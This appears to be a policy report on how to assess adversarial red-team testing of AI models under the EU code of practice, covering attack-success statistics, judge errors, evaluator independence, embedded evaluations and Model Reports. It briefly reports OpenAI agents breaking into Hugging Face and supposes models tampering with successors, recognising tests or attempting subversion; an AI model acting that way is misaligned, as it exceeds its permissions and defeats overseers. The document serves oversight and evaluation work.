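*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested two small models on 5,694 prompts. With five tries per prompt, 771 prompts produced at least one failure on one model and 84 on the other. With 150 tries per prompt, those numbers rose to 1,554 and 290, although the share of all responses that failed barely changed.

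Nguyen and colleagues found an even sharper contrast when they put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. The model gave no harmful answers when they made each request once. When they made each request 100 times, half of the requests produced at least one harmful answer according to their language-model judge, or 42% according to their own informal reading. These results don't conflict, because zero failures in 50 tries is consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8% per try.

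A provider should therefore report how the share of broken goals grows with the number of tries, up to the number that the attacker it describes would have. If it can't run that many, it can extrapolate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) does this with a beta-binomial model that gives each goal its own chance of success. The extrapolation needs some successes, so the provider's clean run would not be enough.

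None of these calculations apply when an expert learns from each failure, because the attempts are not independent. Kaur counts the expert's whole campaign as a single trial, even if it included a hundred prompts.

### Allowing for the judge's mistakes

The calculations so far assume a perfect judge. Now suppose that 1% of the 10,000 attacks actually succeed, and that the judge catches 90% of successes but also flags 2% of failures as successes. It catches 90 of the 100 successes and flags 198 of the 9,900 failures. The report therefore shows 288 successes, or 2.88%, and 69% of those 288 are false.

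If the provider knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards:

True rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

(2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 1%

This correction dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that also allows for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. That uncertainty can be large. Testing this judge on 200 known successes and 200 known failures, for example, would give an interval of zero to about 3% for the true rate. For a number this small, it would be better to have people read all 288 flagged responses and check a random sample of the others for missed successes.

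*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak. A provider that reuses error rates measured on another model assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on both models.

For the provider's clean run, where the reported rate is zero, the formula gives an impossible true rate of about −2.3%. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of failed attacks should have flagged about 200 of the 10,000 by mistake. If the record contains none, either the judge flags far less readily than that or somebody removed the false alarms by hand, and the auditor should find out which.

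The judge may also have missed some successful attacks. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a judge's report of 0% doesn't put an upper limit on the true success rate without independent data, such as human labels. If human labels show what share of successes the judge catches, the provider can divide its limit by that share. If the judge catches 90%, the rough limit of 1.2% becomes about 1.4%. If it catches only 6%, even the 0.03% limit for independent attacks becomes 0.5%.

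A catch rate of 6% is not far-fetched. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses and found one that bad. *INFUSE* (2026) checked judges of indirect prompt injection on 219 items, and *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) checked two jailbreak judges on 100. The false-flag rates for Gao and *INFUSE* in this table are calculations from their other published figures:

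| Judge | Source | Successes caught | Failures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Gao | 97% | 16% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Gao | 65% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gao | 17% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Gao | 6% | 1% |
| Committee of language models | *INFUSE* | 95% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | *INFUSE* | 60% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* | 87% | 5% |
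| Search for refusal phrases | *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* | 87% | 53% |

Gao used three small general-purpose judges and didn't tune their instructions, so larger models may do much better. *INFUSE*'s committee agreed with the human consensus about as closely as the human annotators agreed with each other.

Many studies instead report precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision can mislead because it depends on how often attacks succeed. The HarmBench classifier had a precision of 84% in Gao's sample, where almost half the responses were harmful. On a model with a true attack success rate of 1%, the same classifier would give a rate of about 17%, and only about 6% of its flags would be correct. Gao therefore recommends measuring precision on the same data as the reported success rate.

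*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges did much worse. People labelled 6,642 responses to attacks, and four well-known judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset of them. The sample was unusually hard because it contained only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so the result doesn't show how the four would do on ordinary refusals. StrongREJECT's flags were also unreliable in these tests, since people considered only 1,437 of the flagged responses (22%) harmful.

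Repeated attempts at the same goal raise the chance of at least one false flag. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts and its mistakes are independent, 50 failed attempts have a 39.5% chance of producing at least one flag. Nguyen and colleagues use this example to show that a judge that looks accurate on single responses can still badly inflate the share of goals counted as broken. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

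Sometimes it is best to leave a result out. MLCommons dropped a whole category of attacks from its benchmark figures after finding a fault in the judge, and disclosed this.

### The attacks that are not in the sample

All these limits apply only to attacks like those the provider sampled. Correcting for clustering, repetition or judge error cannot extend them to a method that none of the 50 families uses, because these corrections only change how existing results are interpreted.

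As with live attackers, the provider can try its stored attacks on a model with known flaws, which Kaur calls a positive control. But a high success rate on weak models is not enough to make a set of attacks a good test, because it also matters how often the attacks break an acceptably safe model. Suppose that a whole test campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the campaign would instead break a safe model 85% of the time, the same failure lowers those odds by a factor of only 1.5.

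### What a reader needs to redo the sums

Providers rarely publish enough to check any of this. Kaur reviewed nine public reports from leading developers and found only one harmful-response result with exact numbers of both failures and trials. That result is in Anthropic's report on Claude 2, where 4 of 328 prompts led to at least one harmful response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640, so a reader can't work out how often a user would see one.

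To let somebody else repeat the calculations, a report should give:

- **The goals and the scoring rule:** what counted as a success, and whether the percentage refers to attempts, attacks or goals.
- **Whole numbers:** how many attacks the provider ran, how many times it ran each, how many succeeded, and how many runs crashed or went ungraded.
- **The families:** how the provider grouped the attacks, the size of each family, the assumed correlation and the earlier run it came from.
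- **The conditions:** the version of the model and its safeguards, the randomness settings, and any rule for stopping early.
- **Results by attempt:** the outcome of every try, in order, so that a reader can calculate the rate for 1, 10 or 100 tries.
- **A baseline:** results for the same requests without any attack, with the same number of tries.
- **The judge:** its version, instructions and threshold, and how many successes and failures it got right and wrong against human labels, separately for each model and type of attack.

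The provider can replace each attack and goal with a code number, so outsiders can check the arithmetic without seeing any working jailbreaks. They would still need access to the texts to check that the families and the human labels make sense.

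## Judging the testers' independence, skill and access

A test can be weak even when the provider's calculations are correct, because it will also record no successful attacks if nobody capable tries very hard to break the model. Testers need skill and access to find a flaw, and independence to report it. The AI Act barely addresses these needs. A recital and the documentation rules mention external testing, but neither requires providers to use it. The code of practice has much more detailed rules, but they apply only to signatories.

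### When the code requires outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the code requires adequately qualified independent external evaluators, as well as the provider, to evaluate the model for each systemic risk. A cybersecurity firm's report therefore doesn't meet the requirement for biological weapons. The external evaluators must meet the same standards of rigour and elicitation as the provider's team.

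There are two exceptions. The first is for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer for the risk in question. The second is for a provider that searched for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. The provider must have started its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

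A provider could easily abuse the second exception by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept, then reporting that it found nobody suitable. The appendix doesn't cover evaluators who turn the work down, but it does require providers to offer adequate access, information, time and resources. It makes no exception for providers that run out of time before a launch. An auditor should ask to see the call for evaluators, the terms and the reasons for each rejection.

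The appendix also does not specify how to divide the work between outside testers and the provider's staff. A provider could ask outsiders to measure what the model can do and have its own staff test the safeguards. If the case for release depends on those safeguards, no outsider would have run the most important adversarial test.

To be adequately qualified, evaluators must meet three conditions:

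- **Expertise:** they have significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models.
- **Security:** they have appropriate internal and external information security protocols.
- **Confidentiality:** they have agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if they need access to it.

A virologist who has never evaluated a model doesn't meet the first condition, and neither does a skilled jailbreaker who knows no biology. But an evaluator can be an organisation, so the two could qualify together.

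### What makes an evaluator independent

The code's glossary, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, defines "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also be free from the provider's control over its conclusions, "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies". The code uses "including" to introduce the minimum that a term requires, so an evaluator without a conflict-of-interest policy appears to fail the definition, even if it has never changed a conclusion to suit a client.

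"Dependence" is harder to interpret. Suppose a testing firm earns €4 million a year. If a provider pays it €100,000 for one evaluation, or 2.5% of its income, the firm could afford to lose the client. If the provider pays €2.4 million, or 60%, an unwelcome report could put the firm out of business. The definition plausibly allows the first arrangement and rules out the second, but the code sets no threshold between them. It also leaves open whether dependence includes free computing credits, the hope of future contracts or staff members' hopes of a job with the provider.

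The Commission faces a similar problem when it appoints its own experts to evaluate models. A draft of its rules based independence on whether there was shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources, or a contract in the previous 12 months. The Future of Life Institute (2026) called these criteria relevant but too narrow and weak. For example, a 12-month limit would miss a large contract that ended 13 months earlier.

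Under the code, the provider also chooses its own evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects to such arrangements in general, because safety claims rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also assigned the work, an evaluator wouldn't need to please a provider to get its next job.

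### Access before and after release

Appendix 3.5 is easy to confuse with Measure 3.5, which covers monitoring after release. The measure requires providers to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the model. Both provisions require independence, but the terms differ:

| | Before release (Appendix 3.5) | After release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | By qualifications, for example after a public call | By criteria that the provider publishes |
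| Access | Whatever the evaluation needs, including the model's internal workings where appropriate | The most capable released version, the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and any available chains of thought |
| Can the provider study the test runs? | Only with the evaluators' express permission | Only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and it can't train on them without permission |
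| Protection from retaliation | None stated | Yes, on five conditions |
| Limit on delaying publication | None stated | 30 business days, with rare exceptions |

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It can show an evaluator whether the model refused a request because it recognised the danger or because it misread the question.

The rule on test runs is especially important for adversarial testing because, before release, it stops a provider from patching against each attack as it arrives. The Commission can similarly prevent this by having logging switched off.

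Retaliation can be legal, such as a lawsuit, or technical, such as closing a researcher's account. Jailbreaking often breaks a product's terms of use, so without protection a researcher could lose access for doing what the code encourages. Under Measure 3.5, evaluators have protection as long as they:

- don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission
- don't intentionally access or use sensitive user data in breach of EU law, and handle any they do come across with care
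- don't intentionally use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety and security
- don't use their findings to threaten anyone
- follow the provider's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities

That procedure can't let the provider delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. An unfixed universal jailbreak for weapons questions might justify a longer delay, but embarrassment over the attack success rate wouldn't.

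These protections cover only evaluators the provider has selected. Evaluators who test a model before release should ask for similar protections in their contracts, because Appendix 3.5 doesn't cover them.

### How the AI Office plans to score evaluators

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and it presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026. In June, the European Commission had invited applications to attend from people and organisations with experience of high-quality evaluations, including red-teaming, or a strong record of policy work on the subject. It selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 attended.

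The Office wants evaluators to have domain expertise and the necessary evaluation skills, and to be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational "influence". That word comes from the European Commission's summary of the workshop, and may be stricter than the code's "dependence". A firm that gets 2.5% of its income from a provider doesn't depend on it, but might still be reluctant to upset it.

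A score works better here than a pass-or-fail judgment, because a firm that gets 2.5% of its income from the provider and one that gets 20% might both be acceptable but don't deserve equal trust.

The participants' feedback was positive overall, but they raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence, where the code is vaguest. The Office replied at the workshop and in a written report published on 21 October 2026. A provider should read that report before appointing anyone.

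The report gives the Office's current views, which may change as the field develops. It is not binding, so a low score wouldn't automatically put a provider in breach. But signatories have agreed to interpret the code in line with the Office's guidance, and a provider that hires a low-scoring evaluator should expect to explain why.

People and organisations joined the AI Office's Network of Evaluators by consenting when they took part in one of two earlier workshops, so auditors shouldn't treat membership as accreditation. The July workshop didn't cover the experts whom the Commission appoints for its own evaluations, so an evaluator could be suitable for one role and not the other.

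### Embedded evaluation

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface shortly before release. In an embedded evaluation, they get employee-like access to the provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. In September 2026, leaders of frontier AI companies called for embedded evaluators, and the companies committed to giving them this access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made his pledge on 12 September in response to one from Anthropic.

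The main argument for embedding is that tests of a finished model miss risks inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It also gives three more general reasons:

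- A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do serious harm in that time, for example by tampering with its successor.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of the model.
- A model may recognise that it is in a test.

Apollo does this kind of work, so it stands to benefit from the conclusion. But the second reason is hard to dispute, because nobody can find out through a chat window whether a company monitors its own agents.

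GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that evaluators who work inside a company can get deeper access under stronger security controls. It examines seven design questions, which also make a useful checklist for anyone reading an embedded evaluator's report:

1. **Scope:** which risks and systems did the evaluators examine?
2. **Information gathering:** how did they get their evidence?
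3. **Duration:** how long did they have?
4. **Timing:** at what stage of development did they work?
5. **Terms of engagement:** what did they agree with the company?
6. **Disclosure:** what could they publish?
7. **Escalation:** whom could they alert to a serious problem?

GovAI recommends that developers start now, with continuous assessments and detailed reports at least every quarter. The assessments should cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. Assessing these areas doesn't test whether a criminal can jailbreak the released product, so embedding doesn't replace adversarial testing, but it can make the results more trustworthy. For example, an embedded evaluator could discover that the provider ran an attack set five times with different judges and reported only the lowest success rate.

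More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five demands:

- **Independence:** AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and payment mustn't depend on the findings.
- **Several viewpoints:** companies should embed more than one organisation, and let them report where they disagree.
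- **Transparency:** evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence, subject only to time-limited redactions for a few purposes such as security and privacy.
- **No retaliation:** evaluators need protection from lawsuits, and funding that will survive an unflattering report.
- **Access:** evaluators should see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments can see, and talk to staff one to one.

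The first large pilot is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four partners. Apollo has six people working within OpenAI for four months, with access that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as "scoped". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models.

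According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the work and the choice of partners, but agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge. OpenAI describes access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs.

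Apollo's terms with OpenAI are an example of such limits. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from an offhand remark that turns out to be wrong, but it also lets the company block publication of evidence that only its staff can provide. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers should check for such statements before relying on the report.

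Goodfire's role is different because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Work like this can make a model safer, but a provider that cited it as an independent external evaluation would have to show that the evaluator was free to reach its own conclusions.

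The code does not require embedding. That could change in practice, because signatories must keep up with the state of the art, and the AI Office's January 2027 workshop is about the state of the art in embedded evaluation. In its call for participants, the European Commission asks what access evaluators should have, how long they should stay, and on what grounds a provider may redact or delay a report. It also raises the possibility of cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators, presumably to stop them becoming too close to their hosts.

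### Turning access into evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a good warning. Suppose two evaluators can both read every transcript from a provider's red-teaming. The first reads only the 50 the provider recommended and reports no concerns. The second draws 500 at random, has two experts rescore them without seeing the original scores, and finds that the automated judge missed 40 successful attacks. Only the second evaluator has produced useful evidence about the test, although both had the same access.

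Martino Lena likewise considers access necessary but only a first step, because providers can still choose not to disclose decisions such as when they stopped testing. The same applies to a proposal she mentions from Hungary to put EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, since those teams would still need to know which decisions to ask about.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests building embedded evaluations around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify. One of the four claims in Apollo's OpenAI pilot is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single confirmed attempt would disprove.

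Adversarial testers can also start from a claim specific enough to disprove. An evaluator could disprove "An amateur with a public account and a week to spare can't get usable chemical-weapon instructions", but not "We red-teamed the model for weapons risk". The specific claim also determines what access and expertise the evaluator needs. Here, the evaluator would need the product as sold to run the attacks, a chemist to judge the answers, and the provider's logs to check whether any real user has already succeeded.

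The evaluator also needs enough people and time, and the provider has to take the findings seriously. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they have little influence on decisions. An auditor can check for this influence by looking for a decision that changed because of the findings, such as a delayed launch or a rebuilt filter.

### Can anonymous contributors be adequately qualified?

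Many crowdsourced attacks are anonymous, including HackAPrompt's practice prompts, but there is a decent case for treating the people who wrote them as qualified. The code's examples of expertise include research or engineering experience equivalent to a PhD. A contest measures skill at attacking models more directly than a CV does, and someone who has broken ten leading models has shown that skill, whatever they studied. The definition of an independent evaluator also covers individuals. Contestants who attack a public product don't need confidential information, so the condition about protecting it doesn't apply to them.

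The objection is that nobody can check the other conditions. A username might belong to a virologist, a teenager or one of the provider's own engineers. Even when a winner's identity is known, winning usually shows only that they can attack a model, not that they can judge dangerous answers or store them safely.

The case against is stronger for individuals. But the code requires the evaluation team as a whole to combine technical and domain expertise, so each attacker doesn't need both. A qualified organisation could act as the evaluator, use the crowd as a source of attacks and have its own chemists check the answers. Participants could stay anonymous to the public as long as the organisation knew who they were. Gray Swan's private arenas, which have vetted participants and non-disclosure agreements, are closer to this model than an open game is.

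The testers' identity matters most when their attacks fail, because the reader then has to trust that they were skilled and tried hard, and has little evidence of either if they are anonymous.

### Is a contest organiser independent if the provider pays it?

The code lets a provider pay for a contest as long as this doesn't create dependence on the provider, and Appendix 3.5 requires providers to give evaluators adequate resources. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions are stricter, but they also seem to allow a flat evaluation fee, since they exclude *other* significant business and payment that depends on the findings. An organiser is in a better position if it has several sponsors. Four companies sponsored Gray Swan's autumn 2026 contest, so each probably had less influence over it than a sole client would have.

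On the other hand, only a few companies develop leading AI models, so an organiser that embarrasses a sponsor may struggle to replace it. The organiser may also sell that sponsor private tests or security products. Even if nobody threatens the organiser, it might choose contest targets on which the sponsor is likely to do well.

Payment alone therefore doesn't determine whether the organiser is independent. An auditor should find out what share of the organiser's income comes from the provider and its associates, and what else the organiser sells them. Control over the test matters as much as money. The organiser isn't independent, however small its fee, if the provider chose the forbidden behaviours, set the threshold for success and can veto the report. A fee of a few percent of the organiser's income shouldn't disqualify it if it made those choices itself and can publish without permission.

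Contest prizes complicate the rule against payment that depends on findings, because contestants earn money only when they break something. This encourages them to find flaws, so it doesn't raise the usual worry that testers will go easy on a client. But it may lead them to argue that borderline cases are successes, so the organiser should pay the judges the same amount whatever they decide.

### Who is the evaluator when a provider replays a bought corpus?

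A provider that buys a corpus of attacks could argue that outsiders did the evaluating. They chose the methods and wrote the attacks before the provider's model existed, so the provider couldn't have told them to go easy on it. A seller that has no other business with the provider may also be more independent than many consultants.

But Appendix 3.5 requires external evaluators to "conduct" the evaluation, and writing the attacks is only part of that. In a replay, the provider picks the model version, sets up the safeguards, runs the attacks, chooses the judge and interprets the results. It can also leave out attacks it considers irrelevant. A replay is therefore not an external evaluation, even if independent testers wrote the attacks.

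The second argument is much more convincing. Who owns or wrote the attacks matters less than who runs and scores them:

| Who runs and scores the attacks | Who is the evaluator |
|---|---|
| The provider | The provider |
| The owner of the corpus, through access to the model | The owner, if it is qualified and independent |
| A separate firm with a licence to use the corpus | That firm, if it is qualified and independent |

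A provider-run replay can count towards the provider's internal evaluation, but it can't fulfil the duty to use outside evaluators, even if 2,000 people from outside the provider contributed to the corpus.

Gray Swan runs its private benchmark for outsiders, which is close to the second arrangement. That arrangement is also more secure, because the provider can't train on texts it was never given. The provider would still have to refrain from storing or analysing the test runs without permission, since it could otherwise recover the attacks from its logs.

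Outside evaluators have to meet the same elicitation standard as the provider's own team. A firm hired only to run a fixed set of attacks wouldn't meet it, because it would need the skill, time and freedom to change the attacks when they fail.

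## Assembling the evidence file and checking it is more than paperwork

Good testing helps a regulator only if the results are in a file that someone can check. Under the code of practice, signatories give the AI Office a Model Report when they place a model on the market, and keep more detailed records in case the Office asks for them. Both could be accurate and still not show whether the provider's safeguards work.

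### What the Model Report must contain

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists the contents. For adversarial testing, these items from Measure 7.3 matter most:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with the tasks involved and how the provider ran them, scored them and elicited the model's capabilities
- how the scores compare across model versions and test settings and, where applicable, with human baselines
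- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, plus any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk
- a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk from the fully elicited model
- the access and resources that internal and external evaluators had
- all the safety mitigations, how they meet the code's robustness requirement, and their limitations

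The word "relevant" gives the provider some room to choose what to report. If a provider ran twelve red-team exercises and considers nine of them irrelevant, it will report three. An auditor should ask for a list of every exercise the provider started, including those it abandoned, and the reason for each omission.

Five sample transcripts are enough to show what a test looked like, but they will rarely reveal an uncommon failure. Suppose 1% of 10,000 attacks succeeded. Five random transcripts would include a successful attack only about 5% of the time, and a reader would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Common faults are easier to spot. If the judge mislabels a fifth of the responses, five random transcripts have a 67% chance of including at least one mistake.

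The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples. The provider should record how it drew the first five, because hand-picked samples aren't random. It should also explain what it counts as one evaluation. A provider that tested jailbreaks in 20 languages could count this as one evaluation and supply five samples, or count it as 20 and supply 100.

Measure 7.2 covers the decision to release the model. The provider must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It might write that its case depends on a filter for questions about biological weapons, and would fail if someone found a universal jailbreak for that filter. If that happens, the provider has a clear reason to update the report. The provider must also describe how it made the decision, and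 whether and how external evaluators influenced it.

Under Measure 7.4, the provider must attach any available reports from those evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. It must explain why it chose them, using the code's qualification criteria, or, if it used no such evaluators, show which exemption applied. A confidentiality clause could keep a critical report out of the file, so an auditor should compare the attached reports with a list of every evaluator the provider hired. The evaluators can also tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they had, which makes it harder for the provider to exaggerate what it gave them.

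### The records behind the report

Measure 10.1 requires a detailed description of the evaluations, including their strategies and results, and of the safety mitigations. The provider must keep this documentation for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, Measure 10.1 covers the extra documentation that the AI Act requires for models with systemic risk. Signatories therefore can't leave out the results, even though Annex XI's item on adversarial testing mentions the "measures put in place" but not the results.

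Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions and why they chose a particular method as best practice or state of the art. They needn't store this information in one place and can compile it when the AI Office asks. But a justification written in 2029 for a choice made in 2026 is not very convincing, so the original emails, minutes and test plans are worth keeping.

A provider should keep all raw transcripts, including those of failed attacks. The measure doesn't expressly require them, but a provider that deletes them can't supply the extra samples the AI Office is entitled to request.

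### What evaluation reports tend to leave out

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to report the context of an evaluation. An audit card covers who did the evaluation, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

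To see how much of this developers and evaluators already disclosed, they examined 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025:

| Item | Reports that covered it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 18 |
| Assumptions | 12 |
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Access, computing power and time | 7 |
| Peer review or quality checks before publication | 4 |
| Evaluators' background | 3 |
| Selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 |
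| When the results would become obsolete | 0 |

Even the three reports that covered selection and contracts mostly described the people who provided human baselines, not the main evaluation team.

The last row is especially important for stored attacks, which go out of date. An evaluator could state, for instance, that the results no longer apply after substantial fine-tuning or a change to the filters. Measure 7.2 of the code now has a similar provision, but it applies to the whole case for release rather than to each test.

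These reports predate the code, so they don't show how well signatories comply with it. Staufer and colleagues also scored only how thoroughly each report covered an item. A report that stated there was no review process, and explained why, would have received full marks for that item. A complete audit card can therefore describe a poor test, but readers could at least see that it was poor.

The international network of government AI institutes has published similar advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation department (ISED). It asks evaluators to state the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. They should also explain which users the test represents, because results for ordinary users who ask a question once are a poor guide to results for criminals who rephrase it hundreds of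 times.

### A public card is not the Model Report

An adversarial testing file can contain instructions for breaking the product, so different readers should get different versions. ISED distinguishes between developers who need the details to fix their models, trusted bodies such as governments, and the public. The public version should leave out anything that would help an attacker, but it can still describe how the evaluators built and checked their dataset.

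The code makes a similar distinction. Under Measure 7.7, the AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. A provider acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but must supply without delay an interim report that includes its reasons for proceeding. Measure 10.2 requires providers to publish only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

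When developers release a new model, they often publish a system card describing its tests and safeguards. A test missing from the card may still be in the Model Report, so an outsider can criticise the card for leaving the public uninformed but can't conclude from it that the provider broke the code. The AI Office should judge compliance from the full report and has no reason to accept the card instead.

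### Checking two system cards

Two cards from September 2026 show how to read such documents. One is OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, and the other is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The table combines some of their main claims with related publications from the same companies:

| Item to check | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | GPT-6 Astra, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | One model in two forms, with different safeguards |
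| Sources of attacks | Earlier jailbreaks, real user requests, human red-teamers and automated attackers | External red-teamers, adaptive attackers, a live bug bounty and a Gray Swan benchmark (June 2026) |
| Main result | Refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% | Mythos 5 had the best result so far on the Gray Swan benchmark (June 2026) |
| Details to look for next | Number of requests and tries, the judge, and which safeguards were on | The success rate itself, number of tries, and which form of the model it applies to |

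OpenAI's 91.5% refusal rate is the most specific of these results. The share of requests that the model didn't refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%, or by almost four-fifths. That is a large improvement if the conditions were the same, but the percentage doesn't show who the attacker was or how often a persistent one would succeed. It also covers only the model's own refusals, not OpenAI's separate classifiers and monitoring.

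OpenAI also uses stored attacks sensibly. It replays jailbreaks from earlier testing to make sure they no longer work on Astra, and it runs new rounds of automated red-teaming. The OpenAI safety overview also mentions difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers. None of these descriptions attributes the attacks to a public contest, although the company's external jailbreak testing could include outside contributors.

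There is some evidence that the findings led to changes. OpenAI reports that it improved GPT-5.6's safeguards' coverage of universal jailbreaks found by automated red-teaming. To verify this, an auditor could pick one of those jailbreaks and ask for the date it was found, the change to the safeguards and the result of the retest.

Reviewers of Anthropic's evidence should first check which form of the model each result covers. Anthropic gives Fable extra safeguards for high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If testers fail to get dangerous biology information out of Fable, this shows little about what a Mythos customer could get from the same underlying model. The card names the two forms separately, so reviewers can easily ask which one a result covers.

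The clearest link to crowdsourced attacks is Anthropic's earlier announcement, in June, that Mythos 5 had the lowest score yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, where lower is better. Gray Swan builds such benchmarks from its public contests, so this one probably used crowdsourced attacks. Mythos 5 could rank first whether 1% of attacks succeeded or 15% did. Anthropic's June reporting also has sections on external red-teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty. An assessor should give those sections more weight than the ranking, because live attackers are a harder test than replayed attacks.

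### How New York's audit law became paperwork

New York City's experience with hiring software shows that a legal duty to test can produce very little evidence. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have them independently audited every year for bias by race and sex. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

The main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look.

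For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and the required notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily enough, for example by giving its score more weight than any other criterion, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet that test. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer needed one, which is the problem *Null Compliance* is named after.

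The audits that employers did publish are hard to interpret. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a good reason not to publish them, since doing so could invite a discrimination claim. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to fix a biased tool.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave open how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. An audit can exclude some historical data as long as it discloses the exclusion.

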